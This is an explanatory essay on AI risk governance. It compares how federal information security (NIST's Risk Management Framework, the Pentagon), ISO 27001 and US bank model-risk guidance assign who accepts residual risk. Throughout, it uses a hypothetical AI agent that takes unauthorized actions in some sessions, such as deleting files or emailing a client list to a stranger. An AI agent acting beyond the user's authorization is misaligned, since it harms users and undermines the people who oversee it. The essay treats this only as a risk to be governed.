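# Who should sign off on residual AI risk inside a deploying organization

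## What accepting a residual risk means

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organization has applied its safeguards. Organizations nearly always deploy AI systems with some known residual risk, because repeated testing and added safeguards reduce risk but rarely eliminate it. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to go ahead with a known residual risk. Both terms come from older fields such as information security and product safety, and applying them to AI involves some difficulty. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most AI-specific risk standards predate frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time.

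A deploying organization is any organization that puts an AI system into use or on sale. Some build a model and release it themselves. Others, called downstream deployers, run another company's model in their own product or office, as a hospital or an insurer might. Both have residual risk, but a downstream deployer usually cannot retrain the model and sees less of the test evidence.

### Residual risk and risk tolerance

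The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes security guidance for the federal government, defines *residual risk* in slightly different ways in its online glossary. The term can mean the risk that remains after security measures, after controls or countermeasures, or after risk responses that have been documented and performed. Under any of these definitions, a safeguard that is only planned does not reduce residual risk.

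An organization needs a benchmark to judge whether a residual risk is acceptable. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from corporate risk management between target residual risk, the amount an organization would prefer to carry, and actual residual risk, the amount that remains after management has acted. Actual residual risk should be no higher than the target. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organization has decided in advance that it will bear.

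A tolerance has to be specific enough to check. *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), a companion report from NIST, gives the hypothetical example of a chief executive who declares no appetite for risk from software flaws that already have a patch. Senior leaders turn this into a rule that staff must apply critical patches within 14 days and all others within 120. An auditor can check whether a system meets these deadlines, but the chief executive's statement, read literally, would forbid even a 14-day delay.

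### An example: 200 actions a day

Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent, a program that can use tools such as files and email to carry out tasks for a user. In testing, the agent takes one unauthorized action in 0.2% of sessions. The company expects a million sessions a day, which would mean 2,000 unauthorized actions daily. Engineers add a filter that catches 90% of them, leaving 200 a day. They also know how to fix the underlying fault, but the fix would delay release by two months.

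An organization can respond to a risk by avoiding it, reducing it, sharing or transferring it, or accepting it. NIST's *risk response* glossary entry lists the same options but uses "mitigate" for reduce. The company could avoid the risk by not releasing the agent, or by releasing it without the tools it misuses, but it would give up whatever the agent would have earned or done for its users. It has already reduced the risk with the filter and could reduce it further by waiting for the fix. It could transfer part of the cost by buying insurance, or by writing contracts under which customers bear certain losses. Or it could accept the 200, release the agent and monitor it. An organization can also combine these responses. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a driver who wears a seat belt and also buys insurance.

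Transferring or accepting a risk does not change the number of unauthorized actions. Insurance, for example, may pay for a deleted archive, but it does not restore the archive. Ziosi and colleagues exclude both transfer and acceptance from what they call mitigation because neither reduces harm.

The figure of 200 is less certain than it looks because it depends heavily on the filter's catch rate. If the filter catches 85%, 300 actions a day get through, and if it catches 95%, 100 do, so an error of five percentage points in one test changes the result by half. Opening the wrong calendar and emailing a client list to a stranger also each count as one action, despite the difference in severity.

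Exposure (likelihood times impact) also depends on the period over which it is calculated. Sixty days of release with the filter alone would result in about 12,000 unauthorized actions. If each costs somebody $50 on average, the exposure is $10,000 a day, $600,000 over the sixty days and $3.65 million over a year. As an example of a sensible rule, Quinn and colleagues suggest sending any risk with more than $1 million of exposure to a more senior person. Under that rule, a middle manager could accept this risk if the organization calculates exposure over sixty days, but not over a year. If the rule doesn't fix the period, whoever fills in the form can determine who makes the decision by choosing the period.

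It is hard to settle who may accept 200 incidents a day, partly because much of the harm falls on people outside the company. *Risk management* (2021), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which for a company will often mean its own objectives. The product-safety standard that Ziosi and colleagues prefer for frontier AI defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Under the first definition, a company could compare 12,000 incidents with two months of revenue and decide that the revenue justifies them. Under the second, it would have to consider what happened to the users, and revenue would not offset the harm to them. NIST counts risk to individuals, other organizations and the nation as well as risk to the organization itself.

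### Four roles in one signature

When people say that somebody "signed off" on a release, they conflate four roles: supplying evidence, reviewing it, deciding, and answering for the result.

The test team supplies the evidence. It measured the 0.2% and the 90%, and can report how many sessions it ran and how confident it is in the results. But being good at measurement doesn't qualify anyone to decide whether 200 a day is tolerable. Reviewers then check the evidence, for example, by asking whether the test sessions resembled real ones, or whether the people who built the filter also chose the cases that tested it. Quinn and colleagues want a competent assessor to evaluate safeguards, and describe an auditor's work as independent verification.

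Somebody then compares the reviewed evidence with the tolerance and decides among the responses. Somebody must also answer for the result if the agent later does damage and a customer or a court wants an explanation. The risk owner is the person who must answer for a particular risk and has the authority to act on it. ISO's definition also pairs accountability with authority, though it allows the owner to be an entity as well as a person. A product manager who will take the blame for the 200 actions but cannot switch the agent off lacks the authority a risk owner needs.

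The person who accepts a residual risk may not be the one who has to answer for it. In the process that Quinn and colleagues describe, risk officers compare residual risks with the tolerance, senior management makes the final decision, and the risk owners are then informed. An owner several levels below could therefore have to answer for a risk that someone above accepted. Quinn and colleagues also note that a federal agency might make a system's owner responsible for the system's risks and hold an authorizing official accountable for them. They leave the arrangement to the organization and ask only that it spell out who holds which role at each level.

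Seniority also does not give a manager the authority to accept every risk. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a business manager who decides that keeping customers' pharmaceutical records on an unencrypted laptop is an acceptably low risk. Health-privacy rules do not allow the manager to make that decision, however low the risk seems.

### Ignorance, default and exception

A company can carry a risk that no one has accepted, most simply because no one knows about it. If the test team never ran the agent long enough to see an unauthorized action, the company would release it with the same 2,000 unauthorized actions a day, and no one would have decided whether to accept them. One definition in NIST's glossary describes a risk response as an "intentional and informed decision", and carrying a risk unknowingly is neither intentional nor informed.

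People in the same organization rarely know equally much about its risks, though. Quinn and colleagues write that many security incidents became notorious because senior leaders did not know that managers below them were accepting serious risks. In such a case, the manager has accepted the risk but the chief executive has not.

A second case is tolerating a risk by default, when people know about it but nobody makes a decision about it. In the agent example, the company ships with the filter, an engineer puts the fix on a list of future work, and other work keeps taking priority. Quinn and colleagues call this implicit acceptance. It can happen because the owner knows what to do but lacks the money or staff, or because coworkers disagree about what the tolerance means in practice and the disagreement delays the work. Quinn and colleagues single out one version as dangerous, in which an owner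 ignores a known risk because dealing with it would cost too much or be a nuisance. They leave "ignore" off their list of responses because they consider ignoring a risk to be passive acceptance.

They use "accepted" inconsistently here. They treat a risk that an organization cannot yet afford to fix as implicitly accepted, and say that the risk manager has in effect widened the tolerance for the time being. But when a federal agency enters the same sort of risk in its formal plan of future fixes, they want the risk register to show it as outside tolerance and not yet accepted, while a private company should list it as accepted. The stricter usage, in which acceptance requires a recorded decision, avoids this inconsistency. Nobody at the company has decided to accept the risk it plans to fix, and calling the risk accepted, even implicitly, makes running it sound more deliberate than it was.

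A temporary exception is also different because somebody decides to grant it. Suppose the company's tolerance is 50 unauthorized actions a day and the current level is 200. Accepting a risk within tolerance means judging its level to be fine, whereas an executive who grants an exception agrees that 200 is too many but allows it for sixty days, with the limit still at 50. Quinn and colleagues allow for this in their patching example, provided that leaders understand both what they gain and what could go wrong, and write down the conditions. Staff keep tracking overdue patches in the meantime and may have to escalate the late ones. Renewals can undermine the limit, since a company that extends the sixty days four times has a tolerance of 200 in practice, even if its written policy is still 50. This is a reason for rules like the one they suggest, which requires extra scrutiny of any risk left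 without adequate treatment for more than two fiscal periods.

### What a usable record contains

The written record allows people to tell these cases apart later. NIST's modest example is a computer that somebody might steal from a reception area. The computer holds no confidential data. The likelihood of theft is 75% and the loss would be $2,000, so the exposure is $1,500. Quinn and colleagues list the response as "accept" and have the entry cite a dated decision memo from a named person.

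That is enough for a stolen computer. For fuller records, Quinn and colleagues suggest a description of the risk scenario, the assessment results, the people involved, the dates of the last and next assessments, and the plans for follow-up. Their list omits dissent, which it should include because a reviewer's written objection is some protection against groupthink. They warn of groupthink themselves, and describe it as group decisions that discourage individual responsibility. The list also lacks a date on which the acceptance expires. It has a date for the next assessment, but if nobody holds that assessment, the acceptance continues.

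A record for the agent might look like this:

| Item | Entry for the agent |
|---|---|
| The risk | The agent acts without the user's authorization, about 200 times a day after filtering. The worst case in testing was the deletion of a shared folder. |
| The evidence | Unauthorized actions in 0.2% of test sessions; the filter caught 90%. Plausible range: 100 to 300 a day. Names of the testers and reviewers. |
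| The dissent | One reviewer would wait for the fix, because real sessions run longer than the test sessions did and may go wrong more often. |
| The conditions | The filter stays on. The agent has no access to payments. The company withdraws the agent if the estimate passes 300 a day. |
| The expiry date | Sixty days after release, when the fix is due. |
| The name | Blank |

The condition about 300 a day is harder to meet than it looks, because the 200 are actions the filter misses and so don't appear in its logs. Somebody has to review sessions independently, and at one unauthorized action in every 5,000 sessions, a reviewer would need to go through about 50,000 to find ten. If the company has no budget for that work, the condition has no practical effect.

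A record should also give the reason for going ahead, which can't be inferred from the numbers alone. Under European guidance for general-purpose AI, companies should already give their reasons in the reports they write on each model, according to Ziosi and colleagues. They add that far less is known about how developers decide to use new models internally, often before any public release. A frontier developer's own staff may be running the agent, at 200 or 2,000 actions a day, well before anyone drafts a record for customers.

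The blank line for the name is the one in dispute, and there are four main answers:

- In US federal information security, a single senior official, the authorizing official, accepts the risk and allows the system to operate, under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018).
- In banking, the business that profits from a model owns its risk, through a person or unit with the title of model owner, and independent reviewers can restrict the model's use.
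- In frontier AI companies, top executives decide on the advice of safety staff.
- Some argue that the decision belongs to someone outside the company, such as a regulator, because the people who gain from a release should not be the ones to judge its risk to everybody else.

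## Information security: one senior official signs

A US federal agency may not switch on a computer system until one senior official, called the authorizing official, has accepted the system's risk in writing. The official signs late in a seven-step procedure called the Risk Management Framework. By then, staff have rated how much harm a failure could do, chosen and installed safeguards (which the framework calls controls), and had assessors test them. NIST wrote the framework for the government but lets anyone use it, so the company with the AI agent could adopt it.

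The best argument for a single signatory is that a system stays off until someone signs for it. A federal agency could not tolerate the agent's 200 unauthorized actions a day by default, because somebody would have to accept them before the agent ran. The same person must also judge all of the system's weaknesses, and can't approve the filter and leave the file permissions to a colleague. If the agent later deletes an archive, investigators know whose judgment to examine. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), a web page updated in September 2025, gives accountability as the purpose of the signature.

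### The Authorize step, task by task

NIST divides the Authorize step into five tasks. In the first, R-1, the system owner (the manager responsible for the system) assembles an authorization package. It contains the plan describing the safeguards, the assessors' report on how well they work, and a "plan of action and milestones", which lists the remaining faults and the dates for fixing them. If the system handles personal data, a senior privacy official reviews the package before the authorizing official decides. The agent's system owner would be its product manager. The assessors' report would give the test results for the agent and its filter, and the plan of action would list the fix and its due date.

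The owner assembles this evidence but has limited control over it. The authorizing official determines how independent the assessors must be. When assessors retest a repaired safeguard, they add the new result to the report without changing the old one, so the report would show both the original 2,000 actions a day and the 200.

In R-2, the risk determination, the official or a representative studies the package with the agency's security chief and works out how much risk the system would pose. The office that oversees risk across the agency can add information the package lacks, such as the risk tolerance, the other systems that depend on this one, and the importance of the work it supports. For the agent, the official would compare the package's figure of 200 unauthorized actions a day with the tolerance of 50.

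In R-3 the official chooses a response to the risk, including which faults the owner must fix before the system can run. An accepted fault stays in the assessment report, and staff monitor it in case the risk changes. In a set of answers to common questions, NIST (2021) describes acceptance as a response to risks within the organization's tolerance. The agent is at four times the limit, so acceptance does not easily fit. The official could hold the agent back for two months until the fix is ready, ask the company's leaders for a temporary exception, or reduce the risk.

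R-4 is the decision itself, which can carry terms and conditions. At one unauthorized action in every 5,000 sessions, a cap of 250,000 sessions a day would reduce the expected number of unauthorized actions to 50 a day. An official who doubts the filter could assume a catch rate of 85% and set the cap at about 165,000. The decision document would state the cap, require the filter to stay on and give an expiry date. The official would have to keep checking that the product manager followed these terms.

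The official could also ask for better evidence first. The US Department of Defense applies the framework to military systems through an instruction, DoD (2022), whose options include an interim authorization to test. Under such an authorization, the company could run the agent with a small group of users and have people review the sessions for actions that the filter missed.

In R-5, the official reports the decision and any serious weaknesses to others in the organization. Suppose three of the company's other products rely on the same filter and each has its own authorizing official. Someone who reads all four reports can see how much depends on that filter, which may not be obvious to any of the four officials.

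### Rules that make the signature count

Only the authorizing official may accept risk, and the official cannot delegate the decision. A designated representative can do everything else, including negotiating with the system owner and drafting the risk determination, but NIST says the representative cannot approve the package. This rule is meant to keep managers from accepting serious risks without their leaders' knowledge, though a middle manager in a federal agency may still hide a risk.

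The system owner cannot be the authorizing official either. NIST's reason is that an owner who wants the system running has a conflict of interest in judging whether it is safe to run. DoD wants authorizing officials to come from the parts of the organization that will use the system, not only from the technology office, so that they weigh the mission as well as security. An official chosen this way understands how a delay would affect the mission, but may also share a boss and a deadline with the system owner, which would weaken the separation between them.

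DoD adds checks on authorizing officials. They must be government personnel with relevant expertise in the technology, and their annual performance reviews must cover how well they manage cybersecurity risk. A poor review is a mild penalty compared with the personal liability that some corporate security chiefs have faced. For a system with a "High" or "Very High" level of risk, the chief information officer of that part of the department must record agreement or disagreement before the authorization is issued, but the authorizing official still makes the decision.

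The official normally sets a date when the authorization ends. If the product manager missed the sixty-day deadline for the fix, the agent would have to stop unless the official signed again. NIST also allows ongoing authorization, which has no end date, when monitoring is good enough to keep the official informed. It requires the official to review the risk at a set frequency and acknowledge that it is still acceptable. Under the Pentagon's rules, the official can revoke an authorization at any time.

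Events such as a breach, a new threat, a significant change to the system or a change of official can prompt a new decision before the date arrives. For the agent, a significant change could be a new underlying model or a looser filter. When the official changes, the successor reviews the file and, if the risk is acceptable, signs a new decision document that transfers responsibility. A successor who is unhappy with the risk can start a new authorization or impose tighter terms, but cannot use the new terms to extend the original date. Without this review by the successor, a company could find that the person who accepted the 200 actions left a year ago and that nobody has accepted them since.

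Finally, the official has to consider harm to people outside the agency. In NIST's glossary entry for *authorizing official*, the older definitions cover risk to the agency's operations, its assets and individuals, while the newer ones add other organizations and the nation. An official deciding on the agent would therefore have to count the harm to a client whose details went to a stranger, even if the agency lost nothing. But under the procedure, the client has no part in the decision. The official, who works for the organization that wants the system, estimates the harm on the client's behalf.

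### When more than one official signs

The framework allows joint authorization for systems that put more than one organization at risk. Control CA-6 in NIST's catalog of safeguards, which CSF Tools' *CA-6* reproduces online, requires the appointment of an authorizing official. Two optional additions, called enhancements, allow more signatures. The first has several officials from the same organization authorize the system together, while the second includes at least one official from outside the organization. If a bank ran the agent on its own client files, for instance, an official from the bank and one from the developer could both sign.

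According to NIST, a joint authorization lasts only while the officials agree, so any one of them can end it. This protects the bank from a developer that is too relaxed about the filter. However, the officials are collectively responsible, which gives up part of the advantage of a single signature. After an accident, the bank's official could say that the developer understood the agent better, and the developer's official could say that the bank knew what was in the files.

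A different arrangement, type authorization, suits a standard system that an organization installs in many places. The official responsible for developing the system authorizes the standard version once, and a separate official at each site accepts the risk of using it there. The site official can rely on the developer's evidence but still has to decide whether the system is appropriate for that site and its data.

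The Pentagon also has a committee that can accept risk for systems shared across the department. When it does, the department does not let the receiving organization refuse to deploy the system. The rule prevents every base from reopening the decision, but it weakens the link between accepting a risk and bearing its consequences, because a local official could have to run a system whose risk someone else accepted.

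### Risk owners under ISO/IEC 27001

Many companies instead follow ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, which requires sign-off for each risk rather than for each system. The organization identifies an owner for each risk, who approves the plan for treating it and accepts any residual risk.

This leaves the decision to someone who is often closer to the risk than a senior official would be, and it avoids making one person a bottleneck. But the standard doesn't require risk owners to be senior, and it lets them sign for systems they run. It also doesn't require their acceptance before a system goes live, unless the organization adds that rule. An outside auditor can certify that the company follows the standard, which involves checking that owners accepted their risks, but the auditor does not accept any risk on the company's behalf.

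The larger difference is who looks at the total. Suppose the company divides the agent's unauthorized actions among five owners: one for deleted files, one for misdirected emails, one for calendar mistakes and so on. Each owner sees 40 a day and accepts them because the limit is 50. The company now has 200 unauthorized actions a day, all validly accepted. Its leaders could prevent this by applying the limit to the agent as a whole. They might also notice the total eventually, because the standard requires them to review the program at intervals. Under the federal procedure, the official would see the total before release.

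### Authorization as slow paperwork

Critics of the federal procedure say it has become slow paperwork. Carroll (2026) makes this case about military software in *Outpaced*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology based on public documents and the experiences of people who have been through the process.

There are no good figures on the delay. Carroll searched public and internal government sources for a benchmark and found none. The available numbers are mostly worst cases. One security firm's internal survey of 20 projects found timelines of up to 36 months. In GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, put the figure at up to two years and said AI models would be outdated before they reached users. People also measure the delay differently, with program managers counting from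 the contract award and authorizing officials from the day a complete package arrives.

"Authorizing official shopping", as people in the field call it, does the most damage to the single-signatory model. Allowing only the authorizing official to accept risk does little good if the applicant can pick the official. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, who differ in the documents they want and the risks they will tolerate. No central directory lists them, so program managers ask around for one who has time. Carroll writes that this gives program managers a reason to look for officials who demand less documentation and apply looser assessments.

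Workload is another weakness. An authorizing official may be responsible for hundreds of systems, with only a handful of staff. Authorizations can last up to three years, so an official with 300 systems would have to sign about two a week, or about six a week if they all lasted one year. The official must sign personally but can have others read the packages, and with that workload probably will. Carroll reports that officials often don't know the technology well, and that a package that "looks right" gets through more easily, regardless of how secure the system is. The report's term for the result is "compliance theater", in which assessors complete their checklists without identifying or understanding the risks.

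AI makes this harder because judging a model's training data and completing a compliance package take largely different skills. The Pentagon still puts AI through the same framework, with a tailoring guide for AI systems (DoD, 2025). Federal agencies also have separate rules on accepting AI risk.

Officials also have an incentive to delay. They answer for breaches, but until recently nobody could hold them to account for the consequences of a delay, so asking for one more document was always the safe choice. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because software fixes were waiting for authorization. That is one person's belief about one episode, but keeping a system off can also harm people, and the official doesn't sign for that decision. Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which requires deadlines, an appeal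 procedure and written reasons for delays.

Federal officials lean toward caution because they answer for breaches and not for delivery. A company that copied the federal model might have the opposite problem, too little caution. The executive who signs for the AI agent would probably have a revenue target, and waiting two months for the fix would make it harder to meet. Appointing an authorizing official doesn't by itself make an organization cautious, because that depends on what the official is rewarded and blamed for.

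Much of the criticism concerns the process around the signature. Carroll finds that first-time applicants spend a disproportionate share of the time on the first half of the process, before anyone has installed a safeguard. They look for an official, wait for logins to internal websites, and try to find out which documents that official wants. Program managers blame slow officials, officials blame incomplete documents, and contractors blame changing requirements. These complaints support putting one person in charge of the whole process more than they support taking the decision away from a single official.

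Carroll doesn't propose removing the official either. The report rejects a suggestion from the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group, to skip compliance work before authorization, on the grounds that a financial penalty cannot undo a leak of sensitive data. It recommends publishing each official's area of authority and the controls that matter most, and testing the software by having AI systems attack it continuously. It would also let an authorization from any one military or intelligence official count across the services, for defined classes of system. That last change would make shopping for a lenient official more dangerous, because the most lenient one could then approve a system for everybody. As protections, the report proposes a published set of minimum controls and a list of excluded systems, such as nuclear command and control.

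### The Pentagon's 2025 construct

In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a new approach, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. Katie Arrington, then performing the duties of chief information officer, had said earlier that year that she was "blowing up" the old framework and its authorizations. In its announcement, the Pentagon said the old framework relied too heavily on static checklists and manual processes. The construct has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) and replaces "snapshot in time" assessments with automated, continuous monitoring.

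The Authorize step remains, at least by name. DoD's official chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, matches the new phases to the steps of the old framework and still includes Authorize, apparently in the onboard phase, when a system joins the military network. One of the ten principles in DoD's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* also has "authorization" in its title.

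The authorizing official appears in neither document. In the onboard phase of the DoD chart, the cybersecurity service provider, a team that defends the network, reviews the risk and checks the most important controls. It then connects the system fully, or partially with some isolation and a further review. If the risk becomes high once the system is running, a watch officer from the same provider decides whether to disconnect it.

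The Pentagon still has authorizing officials in practice, but the public outline of the new design doesn't show where the job fits. The chart and the list of principles are short summaries, and neither cancels the 2022 instruction, which requires every system to have an authorizing official. Carroll, writing eleven months after the announcement, still describes these officials as the people who issue authorizations. In GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*, from 2026, chief information officer Kirsten Davies describes changes to the framework and the authorization process as still in progress.

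Continuous authorization is older than the construct. A February 2022 memo from DoD (2022) allowed authorizations with no expiry date, which last as long as the system maintains the required "real time risk posture". The system keeps its underlying authorization, but the requirements for renewing it change. Dropping the expiry date makes sense for software that changes every week, because a three-year-old signature on it means very little. But it relies on monitoring to detect when the risk has grown, whereas an expiry date at least forces someone to look again. A dashboard can count missing security patches but not the actions that the agent's filter misses, so it would look the same whether the filter missed 200 a day or 600.

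The watch officer is a more promising idea. If the agent's filter failed completely, the agent would take about 83 unauthorized actions an hour. An officer on duty could disconnect it within the hour, while a senior official with hundreds of systems might not hear about the failure until the next day. Stopping a system needs less authority than starting one, since a mistaken stop is usually easier to reverse. The chart doesn't show who must then decide whether the agent is safe to turn back on.

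## Banking: the business owns the model's risk and reviewers can restrict it

At banks, the business unit that profits from a model answers for what goes wrong with it, whereas in US federal information security the manager who wants a system running is not allowed to accept its risk. Bank staff outside the unit can restrict how it uses the model. US bank regulators set out this arrangement in 2011, and in April 2026 they replaced it with looser guidance that excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and AI agents.

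The case for making the business responsible is that it can do the most about the risk. The head of the product unit behind the AI agent knows who uses it and for what, controls the engineers' budget, and can drop a feature that misfires too often. If a central risk office owned the 200 unauthorized actions a day, the product unit would be fixing them as a favor to another department, and the fix would compete with work that brings in revenue. When the unit owns them, it treats the fix as one of its own costs. A bank can also divide responsibility for hundreds of models among the people who run them, whereas an authorizing official may have to sign for hundreds of systems.

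The unit doesn't bear the whole loss, though. Its staff might collect a bonus this year for a launch that costs the rest of the bank money next year, so someone with no stake in the launch needs the power to limit it. Separating the roles also means that one side can argue against delay and the other against a dangerous release. In the federal procedure, a single official has to weigh both concerns but is blamed for only one of them.

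### Ownership, controls and compliance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued the 2011 guidance. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), describes a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A typical example is a formula for the chance that a borrower will default. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the text in 2017, with technical changes, as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

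The regulators divided the work into ownership, controls and compliance. The model owner is the person or unit accountable for a model's use and performance, within the bank's policies. Owners must ensure that staff develop and use the model properly and that it has been validated, which means tested to see whether it works as intended. They must also report new or changed models promptly and give validators the information they need. An owner who switched to a new version of the agent without reporting it would break this rule, even if the new version were safer.

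Other people, who may be individuals, a committee or both, are responsible for controls. They measure the risk, set limits, monitor the model and manage the independent review, and they have the authority to restrict the model's use. The FDIC says that if validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should either not use the model or use it only under very tight constraints until the deficiencies are resolved. If the deficiencies are too severe to repair, the bank should reject the model.

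Control staff may also grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation procedures. The regulators wanted other controls on these exceptions, such as a deadline for finishing the validation and limits on the model's use in the meantime. If a bank can't validate a model before using it, for instance because there is too little data, it should tell users and senior management and add compensating controls (substitute safeguards).

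Owners and control staff must both comply with the bank's policies, and the bank needs a way to check that they do. Much of the checking relies on an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired. Each business line can keep its own inventory, but one party must keep one for the whole firm. Each entry should cover the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, any exceptions to policy, and who is responsible for various aspects of its development and validation. It should also give the dates of past and planned validation and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid.

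Internal auditors assess whether the overall framework works, without redoing the validation. They check whether the inventory is complete, whether validators finish on time and whether anyone enforces the limits. They also judge whether validators have the right incentives to find and report problems. Auditors who have done some of the validation should not assess the overall framework.

The board is ultimately responsible, but it usually delegates running the system to senior management. Board members should ensure that model risk, both for single models and in aggregate, stays within their tolerance, and order changes if it doesn't.

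### Effective challenge

Reviewers' power to restrict a model is useful only if they notice problems and other people act on them. Regulators call this "effective challenge", which the FDIC describes as critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

Reviewers have better incentives when they are separate from the developers and the bank pays them for the quality of their reviews. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the agent's launch date has a reason to find the filter adequate. Competence covers both technical skill and familiarity with the business. The agent's reviewer would need to understand language models and know how customers share files, because in a log, an email to the wrong colleague looks much like one to a competitor.

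Reviewers' influence comes from explicit authority, standing in the organization and support from higher management. Influence is probably the easiest condition to fake, since a bank can give a junior employee the title of reviewer and a form to sign. The regulators suggested looking for instances in which validation changed a model or its use. That is a better test than reading the organization chart, but it isn't conclusive. If reviewers have never changed anything, they might be powerless or the bank's models might be unusually good, and an auditor would have to read the objections that management overruled to find out which.

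Under the 2011 guidance, validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in the outcome. But the regulators described independence as "not an end in itself", and they let developers do some of the validation as long as an independent party reviewed it critically and did further work. The engineers who built the agent's filter could therefore rerun their test of its 90% catch rate, as long as an independent reviewer examined their choice of cases and added others.

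### The 200 actions under the 2011 rules

Suppose the company with the agent is a bank that offers it to customers, and the year is 2025, when the 2011 guidance still applied. The agent may not count as a model, because it produces emails and file changes rather than quantitative estimates. The filter probably does count if it scores how likely each action is to be unauthorized. A footnote in the guidance says that approaches outside the definition should still be subject to "a rigorous control process", so assume the bank applies the same rules to both.

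As model owner, the head of the product unit enters the agent in the inventory and gives the validators the test results. These suggest that the agent would take 200 unauthorized actions a day, against a tolerance of 50. The validators would surely call this a significant deficiency, and the control staff would have to keep the agent off or tightly restrict it until the fix arrives in two months.

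The control staff could cap use at 250,000 sessions a day, as in the federal example. That cap would only just meet the tolerance of 50 unauthorized actions a day, and one reviewer has warned that real sessions run longer than the test sessions did. If longer sessions go wrong three times as often, 250,000 of them would produce 150 unauthorized actions a day, and the control staff would have to lower the cap to about 83,000 to stay within the tolerance.

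Testing longer sessions might take another month. The control staff could grant a temporary exception that lets the agent run under the lower cap while the validators finish, and set a deadline for them. After launch, the validators would compare the predicted rate with the rate in a sample of real sessions, and the control staff could raise or lower the cap accordingly. But the exception covers only validation procedures. The guidance doesn't give control staff the power to waive the limit of 50, and an owner who wants 200 a day would have to ask the board or its delegates to change the tolerance.

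If the original test was right, a cap of 83,000 would still leave about 17 unauthorized actions a day. It isn't obvious who has accepted them, because the owner answers for them, the control staff chose the cap and the board set the tolerance. Owners must ensure that their models have been through "appropriate validation and approval processes", but the regulators left each bank to decide who gives the approval. The 2011 rules are therefore clearer about who answers for a residual risk than about who accepts it. A bank could fill the blank line in the agent's record with the owner's name, but it would need its own policy giving owners the authority to accept the risk.

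### When the owner is paid to launch

One objection is that an owner whose pay depends on launches will accept too much risk, and regulators largely agreed. The FDIC warns that a model's users are less likely to challenge a result that gives them an advantage and may think the risk is low simply because the results look favorable. The usual reply is that this is why the owner doesn't control the limits.

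The owner may also have a reasonable argument against a limit. Suppose the unit earns ten cents a session. A cap of 83,000 sessions would cost it about $91,700 a day in revenue and prevent about 183 unauthorized actions. If each action causes an average of $50 in harm, the cap would avoid about $9,200 in harm. The owner could sincerely argue that the cap costs ten times what it saves.

This calculation has two problems. The average of $50 may leave out rare disasters, such as the loss of a large client's files, that a short test is unlikely to reveal. Also, the unit receives the revenue while much of the harm falls on customers. If the owner's case is still convincing after allowing for both, the board can raise the tolerance and record its reasons. The reviewers' limit is useful even if it is too strict, because it prevents the owner from settling the question alone.

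The reply is weaker in practice because reviewers work for the same bank. The senior managers who decide their budget and promotions may also need the revenue from the launch. JPMorgan had a major trading loss in 2012, the year after the guidance came out. Its reviewers had approved a flawed risk model while the trading unit pressed them to hurry. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, adds that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit. Both companies collapsed in accounting scandals, so they aren't close parallels, but they show that a company can have an oversight department and still fail to control its risks.

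There is also little evidence of how well the division works when banks follow it. The 2011 guidance gives no figures on how often reviewers stopped or restricted a model, and neither does the American Banker piece, which praises the guidance as the governance standard for fifteen years. The design is plausible, and it deals with the conflict of interest more directly than a rule that only appoints a senior executive. But if the owner and the reviewers cannot agree, the dispute goes to senior management, so senior executives may still decide the hardest cases.

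### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 text. The OCC's notice is Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), says the new text should be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is much shorter than the 2011 text and mostly describes "sound practice", where the 2011 text told banks what they should do.

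| | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for a model | A model owner, with business units generally responsible for the risk | Individuals responsible for key activities; no model owner |
| Who can restrict its use | Control staff | No particular role |
| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence, and standing and influence |
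| Use before validation | When validation isn't feasible, or under a temporary exception | In certain circumstances, such as an urgent business need |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| The board | Keeps model risk within its tolerance | No role described |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |

Named responsibility remains, but in a weaker form. The agencies still want banks to identify the individuals responsible for key activities "from development through validation and ongoing monitoring", and to deal with conflicts of interest between them. But those activities all concern building and checking the model, so a bank could name a developer, a validator and a monitor for the agent without naming anyone responsible for the decision to release it to customers.

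On validation, the agencies now say that quality depends on the "rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". This is a smaller concession than it sounds, because under the 2011 guidance independence was already judged by actions and outcomes, and the new guidance still calls for reviewers independent enough to stay objective. The statement is also right as far as it goes, since a separate department can do careless work. But an outsider can check a reporting line in an afternoon, while judging rigor means going through the review itself. A bank that moved its validators into the product unit could now defend the move more easily.

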